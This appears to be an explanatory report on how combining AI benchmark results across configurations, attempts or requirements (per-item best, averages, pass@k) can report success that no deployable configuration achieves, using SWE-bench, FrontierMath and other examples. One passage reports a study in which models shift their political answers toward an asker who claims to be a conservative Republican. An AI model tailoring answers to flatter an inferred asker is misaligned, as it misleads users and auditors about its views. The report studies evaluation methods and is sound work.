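# Aggregate evaluation scores that report success when no individual configuration succeeds

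## Configurations, items and headline scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to judge what an artificial intelligence model can do and whether it is safe to release. The public usually sees a headline score, which is one number or verdict that summarises the testing, such as 79% on a coding test or a pass on a safety test.

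A headline score often combines results from several configurations, which may differ in model version, instructions, settings and supporting software. Some ways of combining the results produce a success that no single configuration achieved. Whether this happens depends on what varied between the tests and how the results were combined.

### What a test measures

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To get answers from it, an evaluator has to choose which version of the weights to load, what text to send, how to pick words from the probabilities the model computes, what software to run around it, and which filters to leave on. A complete set of these choices is a configuration, and each task or question in the test is an item. Every benchmark score is therefore the score of some configuration on some items.

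*SQBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing workplace tasks, defines a configuration as a base model plus the parameters used to call it, so one model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations. The definition in this report is broader and has five parts.

A **checkpoint** is a model's weights at one point in training, and one product name can cover several checkpoints. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the update, gives results for both. In one test, the model must find the only protein design in five that binds to its target. The July version succeeded on 7.6% of problems within four attempts, and the August version on 5.27%. A gap that small may be partly noise, but anyone asking how GPT-5.6 Sol did on this test still has to specify the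 version.

The **prompt** is the text that presents the item to the model. *State of What Art?* (2024) measured how much the wording matters by giving models many paraphrases of the same instruction. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one small model, Flan-T5-large, by 28 percentage points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Those models are old, and newer ones vary less on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and settings, no wider than the variation between repeated runs of one setup.

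**Sampling settings** control how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0 it takes the most probable word, and higher temperatures give less probable words a better chance. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Reasoning effort, meaning how much work the model does before it answers, also counts here as a sampling setting. OpenAI ran its safety tests of GPT-5.6 at the lowest available effort, because most usage is at that level, and its capability tests at the highest.

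A **scaffold**, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which require web browsing and file reading. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank, so a fixed correction for the scaffold would not solve the problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet under one scaffold and came last under another.

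**Safeguards.** Filters around a model can completely change its answers on some items. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When Anthropic ran offensive cybersecurity tests with the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. In ordinary use, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, so a score for "Fable 5" on those items is partly a score for Opus. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) continued the pairing in November.

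A full description of a configuration therefore takes several lines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to evaluation, recommends reporting the limit on output length, the rule for extracting answers, the prompt, the sampling settings, the exact checkpoint, the selection of tasks and the uncertainty. Headline scores rarely come with these details, which can change from one model release to the next. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes such changes in Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with three tools. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed one tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five trials at maximum effort. A chart of those scores by release date would reflect changes in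 both the models and the setup.

### The table behind the score

The full results of a test fit in a table with one row for each configuration and one column for each item. Write $x_{c,i}$ for the cell where configuration $c$ meets item $i$. It holds 1 if the configuration solved the item and 0 if it did not, or a fraction where the test gives partial credit. Since most configurations involve some randomness, a second run may fill the cell differently. The score of one configuration on $n$ items is the mean of its row:

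$$s_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{c,i}$$

Take a test of ten tasks with a pass mark of 70%, and two configurations, A and B.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Solved by A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

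Configurations A and B both fail overall, but each task is solved by at least one of them. Counting a task as solved when either configuration solves it therefore gives a score of 100%.

A headline score is a rule for reducing the table to one number, and a pass or fail verdict is such a rule with a threshold added. Three common rules give these results for A and B:

| Rule | Formula | Result | At a 70% pass mark |
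|---|---|---|---|
| Best single configuration | $\max_c s_c$ | 60% | Fail |
| Average over $m$ configurations | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_c s_c$ | 60% | Fail |
| Per-item best | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_c x_{c,i}$ | 100% | Pass |

The best single configuration and the per-item best use the same two operations in a different order. To find the best single configuration, the evaluator averages each row and then picks the highest average, so the same configuration has to answer every task. For the per-item best, the evaluator picks the highest cell in each column and then averages, so the configuration can change from task to task. To get 100% in practice, someone would have to send tasks 1 to 4 to A and tasks 7 to 10 to B, but nothing in the table distinguishes the two groups before the answers are marked. A and B are each deployable configurations, meaning that someone could use either as it stands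 without knowing the right answers in advance. The bottom row of the first table is not a deployable configuration. Other rules, such as unequal weights or a different configuration for each benchmark, can also produce a passing score when every configuration fails.

The maintainers of SWE-bench publish a verdict for every submission on every item, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting grid of 134 submissions by 500 items. The two leading submissions each solve 396 items, or 79.2%. Both solve 378 of the same items, and each solves 18 that the other misses. Their per-item best, which counts an item as solved if either submission solves it, is therefore 414 items, or 82.8%. With a pass mark of 80%, the per-item best would pass even though neither submission would. The top ten submissions together solve 449 items.

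The ten-task example exaggerates the effect for clarity, since A and B each solve six tasks but have only two of them in common. Among the leading SWE-bench submissions, the stronger of two typically solves about 93% of the tasks the weaker one solves, so the per-item best score can be only slightly higher than the stronger submission's own score. The difference could be larger for configurations with less overlap.

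The same grid also makes it hard to tell how well a given model does. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved between 168 (34%) and 317 (63%) of the items. Different teams built them at different times, so the spread reflects engineering effort as well as scaffold design. Only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable label for the model.

### Three kinds of claim

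A headline score can describe one configuration, as in "A solves 60% of the tasks". A buyer who intends to install A needs this figure. A score can also describe the average across configurations, as in "this model's configurations score 60%". This is the expected score of a configuration drawn at random from the ones tested, and it changes if the evaluator adds a weak scaffold to the list, even though the model is the same. Finally, a score can describe what is reachable, as in "each task is solved by at least one configuration". This score is 100%, which is good evidence that none of the ten tasks is beyond the model's ability.

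A reader can mistake a claim about the combined reach of several configurations for a claim about one of them. Each task is solved by A or B, but neither solves every task. In a press release, the true claim that every task is solved by some configuration and the false claim that one configuration solves every task can easily be worded the same way.

*State of What Art?* drew part of this distinction for prompts. Its maximum performance is the score of the best prompt, which suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product. Its average performance is the mean score over all the paraphrases, which shows how well a model copes with changes of wording. On a task of finding rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first by maximum performance at 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Each 0.74 is still the score of one configuration, because one prompt has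 to serve the whole task. However, the evaluator chose that prompt by looking at the scores, so the paper advises developers to check it on fresh samples.

Claims about what a model can reach matter most when the concern is what someone could make it do. OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". In the same report, it calls its capability evaluations a lower bound because other prompts, scaffolds or further training might bring out more. The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound covers the effort settings that OpenAI offers and the lower bound allows for everything it did not try. A high score shows that the model can reach a capability, but a low score does not rule that out, because it covers only the configurations tested.

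### A model-level average in practice

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) contains all three kinds of claim. The benchmark gave agents 150 tasks of sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes and design proposals, into folders. It scored each result from 0 to 100 by how closely the folders matched the hierarchy in the original source. Nine models, each in five scaffolds, made 45 configurations, each run once on every task. The main table has a row for each configuration, and a table in the appendix gives each model's mean over the five scaffolds.

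| Model | Lowest configuration | Mean of five | Highest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.5 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 57.9 |

Ou and colleagues claim little for their averages. They write that an average "summarizes the contributing configurations and preserves their access, stopping and sampling qualifications". Any limits on the runs, such as which tools an agent had and when an episode ended, therefore apply to the average too. The quoted sentence is about the mean over the three kinds of task, but it holds at least as well for the model figures, which are built from such means.

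The model mean is a good stand-in for the individual rows on InfoOrgBench because the scaffold made little difference. Averaged over models, each scaffold moved the score by less than one point, while the model means span about 27. Starace, by contrast, found a difference of 28 points for a single model, so how much a model mean hides has to be checked for each benchmark. Even on InfoOrgBench, none of the five Claude Haiku 4.5 configurations scored the model's mean of 55.1, and a team that runs the model in Codex should expect 52.5.

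Ou and colleagues also measured reach for GPT-5.6 Terra by using the reference answers to pick the best of three identical Codex runs for each task. This gave a score of 68.8, which they label an upper bound. The three runs scored 64.4, 64.0 and 64.4, and these scores describe a single configuration. The model's mean over all five scaffolds is 64.7. Two methods of combining the same three runs without the reference answers scored 64.1 and 64.8.

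## When an average can pass although every configuration fails

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If each configuration gets a single score and passing means reaching a minimum mark, the average can pass only if at least one configuration does. The overall score can pass while every configuration fails only if the test adds a further requirement, sets a target in the middle of the scale, or combines results by a rule that is not really an average.

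### One score and a minimum mark

Suppose $m$ configurations answer the same $n$ items. Item $i$ counts for a share $w_i$ of the test, whichever configuration answers it, so configuration $c$ scores $s_c = \sum_i w_i x_{c,i}$. The evaluator then averages these scores, giving configuration $c$ a weight $\lambda_c$. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Write $s_{\max}$ for the score of the best single configuration. Then

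$$\sum_{c=1}^{m}\lambda_c s_c \;\le\; \sum_{c=1}^{m}\lambda_c s_{\max} \;=\; s_{\max}$$

Replacing every score with the highest one cannot lower the sum, which gives the inequality. The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. If the average reaches the pass mark $T$, then $s_{\max}$ does too, so at least one configuration passes.

The same argument applies to a score that has to stay low, such as the share of harmful requests a model complies with. The average cannot be lower than the lowest score, so if the average is under the limit, at least one configuration is too. This reasoning also holds for the median and any other summary that always lies between the lowest and highest scores.

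A passing average shows only that at least one configuration passes. If nine configurations score 69 and one scores 80, the average is 70.1, which clears a mark of 70 although nine of the ten fail. A buyer who sees only the average cannot tell which configurations pass.

### Which pass rules are safe to average

Many tests give each configuration more than one score. If there are two, such as usefulness and safety, each configuration is a point on a chart, and the pass rule divides the chart into passing and failing regions. The average of two configurations lies on the straight line between their points, at the midpoint if they are weighted equally.

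A set of points is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because a line between its tips leaves the shape. Every average of failing results also fails if and only if the set of failing results is convex.

A weighted average of failing results can pass exactly when the set of failing results is not convex. If the set is convex, the average of two failing results lies on the line between them, so it also fails. Averaging that result with a third failing result gives another failure, and so on for any number. If the set is not convex, some pair of failing results has a passing result on the line between them, so two configurations with those results have a passing average when weighted in the right proportion.

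With one score and a minimum mark, the failing results are all the numbers below the mark. These form an interval, which is convex, so the proof above is a special case. Two common pass rules have failing sets that are not convex.

### Several requirements at once

Suppose a developer requires scores of at least 75 each for usefulness and safety. Configuration A answers nearly everything, including requests it should refuse, and configuration B refuses too much.

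| | Usefulness | Safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | Fail |
| B | 60 | 95 | Fail |
| Average | 77.5 | 77.5 | Pass |

On the chart, the passing results fill the upper right corner and the failing results form an L around it. A sits at one end of the L and B at the other, and the line between them cuts across the corner. The average passes only if the mix is fairly even, with A's weight between about 43% and 57%. If both pass marks were 80, no mix would pass, because the two scores add up to 155 for A, B and every mixture, and passing would require at least 160.

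An evaluator could avoid the problem by merging the requirements into one, for instance by requiring that usefulness and safety average at least 75. If every configuration scores below 75 on this combined measure, the average over configurations must also be below 75, so it can no longer pass when all of them fail. However, A and B now both pass with 77.5, even though A scores only 60 for safety.

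A merged score hides more when configurations often meet some requirements but miss others. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests how well models play a user with a given set of traits. On 1,172 tasks that combined several traits, GPT-6 Luna earned 65.6% of the available credit but met every requirement on only 45.9% of tasks. GPT-6 Sol earned 82.5% and met every requirement on 69.8%. With a pass mark of 60%, both models would pass if scored on credit, but only Sol would pass if scored on the share of tasks fully met.

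Some benchmarks set a minimum for the overall score and another for each component. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary digital work, a task passes when its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. An overall score of 85% is a weighted average of 4.25 on that scale. Suppose four components count equally, and two configurations score 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, 5, 5, 5 on the same task. Both average 4.25, but both fail because of the 2. Averaging the two configurations component by component gives 3.5, 5, 5, 3.5, which still averages 4.25 but has no score below 3, so the averaged result passes.

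*EverydayBench* avoids this by applying the rule to each run before counting the passes. Using pass rates instead of mean scores also affects rankings. Among the benchmark's 19 main configurations, the coding agent Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol came seventeenth by mean score but eighth by pass rate. This case is unusual, since the two rankings have a correlation of 0.90.

### A target in the middle of the scale

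For some properties, a result can be either too high or too low. An auditor of political bias, for example, wants a score near zero, so a score too far in either direction fails. If one configuration leans left by 1 point and another leans right by 1 point, their mean is zero.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe a case where the cancellation is exact. They gave small open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. A model that always picks the first option scores about +4.36 on the social axis when "strongly disagree" comes first, well into the authoritarian half. When the options are reversed, it lands equally far into the libertarian half. The average over the two orders is zero, the centre of the compass, although the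 answers have nothing to do with politics.

Debevc and colleagues average over orderings to remove habits such as a fixed preference for one position. This works for models that score away from the centre, since such a preference could not have put them there. But averaging cannot distinguish a moderate model from one that answers at random, and they warn that "coordinates near the origin do not prove centrism". When they measured how much language, wording and answer format change the score, they also analysed each political persona separately, because opposite shifts could cancel if the personas were pooled.

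Larger models can lean in opposite directions for a different reason. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put the same propositions to six models, once with no introduction and once after the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Their scale runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The last column below is the mean of the two scores.

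| Model | No introduction | Conservative asker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | −0.41 |

If an auditor counted any score within 0.45 of zero as neutral, all three means would pass even though all six individual scores would fail. Törnberg and Schimmel don't average the scores this way; they recommend reporting how far the score moves when the asker changes. Failing scores can average to a pass only when they fall on both sides of the neutral band. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50, so any average of its two scores is still on the left.

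The mean does not fairly describe what a mixed population of users receives, because none of those users gets a neutral set of answers. The mean also depends on who is in the population. GPT-5 would average zero if about 70% of users introduced themselves as conservative Republicans and the rest gave no introduction, but it would average −0.76 if only 20% did.

Errors in confidence can cancel in the same way. Suppose configuration A has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, while B has an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 80%. A is overconfident by 20 points and B is underconfident by 20. Averaged across the two, confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so a test that allows a gap of 5 points would pass the average but fail each configuration.

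Measuring each configuration's distance from the target before averaging fixes this problem. A and B are each 20 points from the target, so their average distance is 20. GPT-5's two scores are 1.07 and 0.47 from zero, an average of 0.77. Distance is a single score with a maximum passing value, so the limiting case applies again. If the average distance is within the tolerance, at least one configuration is within it.

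A similar step works when there are several requirements. The evaluator subtracts the pass mark from a configuration's score on each requirement and takes the lowest result as that configuration's worst margin. In the usefulness and safety example, A misses the safety mark by 15 and B misses the usefulness mark by 15, so the worst margins average −15, which correctly fails.

### A majority on every requirement

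A headline result can mislead in the same way without averaging scores if it reports how many configurations pass each requirement and each configuration fails a different one.

| | Accuracy | Security | Speed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Number passing | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

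"Most configurations pass every requirement" is true if it means that each requirement is met by most configurations, and false if it means that most configurations meet all the requirements.

Legal scholars know this pattern as the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three judges hearing a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only the first point, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a court that votes point by point finds the defendant liable. But two judges think the defendant is not liable, so a court that votes on the outcome reaches the opposite verdict.

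Their next example has the same pattern as the table. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so every condition has majority support but nobody supports the sacrifice. List and Pettit explain that the majorities consist of different people, and there may be nobody who belongs to all of them. They then prove that the same problem affects any procedure that shares certain features with majority voting.

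A court faces a real dilemma here because its judges are giving opinions about the same facts, and a majority may be more reliable than any one judge on whether a contract was valid. Configurations are different systems, so B and C being fast does not make A faster. Someone who has to install one configuration needs to know whether any of them meets all three requirements, so the evaluator should decide whether each row passes before counting.

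The same thing happens in elections. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes three voters who each back Democrats for two of three offices and a Republican for the other, with each voter choosing the Republican for a different office. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats. Brams and colleagues also examined the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters on 28 propositions in 1990. Not one voter had chosen the winning combination, though Brams and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very surprising with 268 million possible combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence, because they allow only eight combinations of yes and no. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination, which ranked fifth of the eight.

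With only two requirements, majorities have to overlap. If more than half of the configurations pass each, at least one passes both. This follows from a general bound. Let $f_j$ be the share of configurations that fail requirement $j$, and let there be $r$ requirements. Then

$$\text{share passing everything} \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{r} f_j$$

Every configuration that fails overall fails at least one requirement, so the sum counts it at least once. Those that fail several requirements are counted several times, so the true share of overall failures can be smaller than the sum but never larger. For A, B and C, each $f_j$ is one third, and the bound is zero.

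The bound weakens as the number of requirements grows. Suppose there are 20 requirements and 95% of configurations pass each one. The failure shares add up to 20 × 5% = 100%, so every configuration could fail at least one requirement. The actual share that passes all 20 depends on how the failures are distributed across configurations.

| How the failures fall | Share passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| Each configuration fails a different requirement | 0% |
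| Failures are independent of one another | 36% |
| The same 5% of configurations fail every requirement | 95% |

If 99.9% of configurations passed each of 20 requirements, at least 98% would pass all of them. Separate pass rates are therefore informative when failures are very rare or requirements are few. Otherwise, the evaluator has to count the configurations that pass every requirement.

The bound also holds for the answers of a single configuration. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of the figures that financial analysis agents report, checks each figure's value and its provenance, and calls the second check binding. It gives two cases in which 90% of figures pass each check. In the first, the 10% that fail the binding check all have the right value, so 80% pass both checks. In the second, the same 10% fail both checks, so 90% pass both. These are the lowest and highest joint rates possible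 when each check has a 90% pass rate.

*DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written code, reports how many solutions are both correct and secure, alongside the separate counts for each property. The separate counts alone would leave this number uncertain, because if 6 of 10 solutions are correct and 6 are secure, anywhere from 2 to 6 could be both.

Joint rates can be far lower than a recorded pass rate suggests. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied four checks to 84 results that a benchmark had recorded as passes, and only 19 (23%) survived all four. Between a third and a half of the flagged tasks failed just one check, so dropping any check would have let some of them through. Two of the checks rely on a language model's judgement. With only the other two, 34 of the 84 results (40%) would have survived.

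### Choosing the best configuration for each item

The per-item best produces a false pass even without a second requirement or a target band. In the ten-task test it was 100%, although any average of the two configurations is 60%. The guarantee does not apply to it because it is not a weighted average of the rows.

It can never be lower than the score of the best single configuration:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c x_{c,i} \;\ge\; \max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{c,i}$$

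This holds because, on each item, the best result across all configurations is at least as good as the result from any given configuration. Averaging over the items preserves the inequality, so the left side is at least as large as every configuration's score, including the highest. The two sides are equal only when a single configuration does at least as well as all the others on every item.

When each item is scored right or wrong, the gap between the two sides is the share of items that the best single configuration misses but at least one other solves. The gap is 40 percentage points in the ten-task test and 3.6 points for the two leading SWE-bench submissions.

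The gap between the per-item best and the individual scores can grow with the number of configurations. If ten configurations each solve a different tenth of a test, each scores 10%, but their per-item best is 100%. If all ten solve the same tenth, their per-item best is only 10%. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to check which items each configuration solved. The same calculation is applied to repeated attempts when an item counts as solved if any attempt solves it.

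With one score and a minimum mark, a false pass can still occur in two ways. First, if the configurations answer different mixes of items, the item weights $w_i$ differ between configurations, and a pooled score can pass although no configuration would pass the full test. Second, if the highest of many noisy scores is selected, it can clear the mark by luck, even if every configuration's average over repeated runs would fall below the mark.

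## Counting an item as solved if any attempt solved it

A configuration can solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next, so evaluators often run it several times and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. An item's pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items. Pass@1 is the ordinary score.

### How pass@k works

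Suppose a configuration solves an item with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from $n$ recorded attempts, of which $c$ succeeded. The standard method looks at every possible choice of $k$ attempts from the $n$ and finds the share that includes at least one success:

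$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower term counts all the choices, and the upper term counts those made up entirely of failures.

With five attempts, two successes and $k = 2$, there are ten ways to choose two attempts, and three of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 3/10$, or 70%. A simpler method puts the observed success rate of 40% into the first formula, giving $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, but its estimates are too low on average. The counting method is unbiased, and Yang (2026) notes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator.

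The counterpart of pass@k is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, often written pass^k. It equals $p^k$, and its estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. In the example, only one of the ten pairs consists of two successes, so the estimate is 10%. The same five attempts give 70% for at least one success in two attempts and 40% for success in a single attempt.

The two measures move further apart as $k$ grows. With eight attempts:

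| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The middle column is the relevant one for a mathematician who can check a proof, because one good attempt is enough. A company that uses an agent to handle eight bookings needs all eight to be right. An agent that succeeds on 90% of bookings would get all eight right less than half the time, although its pass@8 is almost perfect.

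Pass@k is also misleading when a model can guess the right answer. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time.

### When more attempts change the winner

The ranking of two configurations can reverse as $k$ rises, because pass@k depends on how each configuration's successes are spread over the items. Suppose one configuration always solves 60 of 100 items and never solves the other 40, while a second has a 20% chance of solving any item on each attempt.

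| Attempts | Always solves 60 items | 20% chance on every item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 16 | 60% | 97% |

The first configuration is three times as good on a single attempt, but the second overtakes it at the fifth.

Researchers cite this pattern in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model for answers that a program verifies as correct. In several published comparisons, the trained model solves more items than the original model when each gets one attempt per item, but fewer when each gets 256. Some researchers conclude that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

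Yang found that this result can depend on the token limit, which caps the length of each response. He compared a small trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with the model it was trained from, on the same 1,000 prompts at three token limits. A response that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong.

| Token limit | Original model's responses cut off | Trained model's responses cut off | Does the original model overtake? |
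|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, with statistical support |

The original model writes longer responses, so a tight length limit lowers its score more. Someone who sees the pass@k curves but doesn't know the limit could reach either conclusion.

The evidence for the published reversals is also weaker than it looks. Pass@k at 20 attempts and at 21 comes from nearly the same data, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead required evidence of both an early lead and a later loss. Of nine public trained models tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for the number of comparisons. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with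 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind the original at high $k$, but the evidence did not establish a loss for two models with 7 billion.

Two problems from a 2024 mathematics competition show how a real reversal happens. The original model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Training therefore raised the average success rate on the pair from 11% to 41%. But at those rates, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems at least once in 50 attempts, while ProRL would solve only one.

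### Attempts by different configurations

The attempts need not come from the same configuration. If each of several configurations makes one independent attempt at item $i$, and configuration $c$ succeeds with probability $p_{c,i}$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \prod_{c}(1 - p_{c,i})$$

When the configurations are identical, this is pass@k. When they differ in prompt, scaffold or model, it is the expected per-item best.

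Mixing configurations raises the result most when they are good at different items. Suppose configuration A solves item 1 on 80% of attempts and item 2 on 20%, while configuration B does the opposite. Each scores 50%. Two attempts by A have a 96% chance of solving item 1 at least once and a 36% chance for item 2, an average of 66%. One attempt by A and one by B have an 84% chance for each item.

Evaluators who combine results from different models rarely set the number of attempts in advance. They usually collect whatever runs exist and count the items solved at least once. This count never falls as runs are added, so it can rise even if the models don't improve. It also favours the group of models with the most runs.

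In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, evaluated five systems on ten problems. Each problem was solved by at least one system, setting aside faults in citation and exposition, so the per-item best was 100%. The best single system, a scaffold called ProofCouncil, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil is built on, solved seven when tested directly. First Proof put "up to 9/10" in its headline, which is the score of a system that someone could run. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, while the direct test of Astra cost $36.

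### The FrontierMath study

The most detailed comparison of a single run with a per-item best uses FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early research level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 any model had solved on any run. The best score on a single run was 29%.

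The author first ran GPT-5 32 times.

| Runs | Solved at least once | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

These runs used medium reasoning effort because a software fault prevented the author from using high effort as intended. On Epoch AI's standard setup, high effort scored only two points more than medium. The runs also had ten times the usual token budget. GPT-5 had scored 25% with the usual budget.

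Earlier research had suggested that pass@k rises by a constant amount each time the number of attempts doubles. If so, enough attempts would solve every item. Here the first doubling added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5, and the author guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

To check, the author took ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This rules out there being many unsolved problems that GPT-5 could solve with a moderate number of extra attempts, but it can't show that any particular problem is impossible. A problem with a 3% chance of success per attempt would still go unsolved in 100 attempts about one time in 20. The author gives the example of a ten-step problem where GPT-5 has an even chance of completing each step. GPT-5 would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once, and the author would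 still call that problem within reach.

The second part of the study added every other FrontierMath run that Epoch AI had collected, making 127 runs from six sources.

| Source | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, run by OpenAI | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
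| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Of these, 140 were solved by at least two sources, so the author concluded that the models had fairly similar skills. ChatGPT Agent was the exception. It was the only one with web search, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results.

Much of the gap between 29% and 57% came from repeated runs. One run of GPT-5 solved 85 problems, and 31 more runs added 49. The other five sources then added 31. The split would be different with another starting point, but a single model can solve far more problems across many runs than it does in one.

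The Epoch AI author calls 29% "the number to consider" for someone who wants a model to solve problems of this kind. The 57% describes what is within reach, and the author treats it as a sign of what later models may do reliably, reasoning that a model that can sometimes produce the right ideas has already done the hardest part. A user could have reached 57% in practice only by knowing which of the 127 runs to trust on each problem.

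The author estimated how far the 57% could rise if Epoch AI kept rerunning the same models. Extrapolation suggested gains of about 1 percentage point from GPT-5 and 6 from ChatGPT Agent, and the author assumed another 6 from everything else. Assuming no overlap between these gains, the ceiling is 70%. Allowing for errors in another 10% of the problems, the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

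### The per-item best as a forecast

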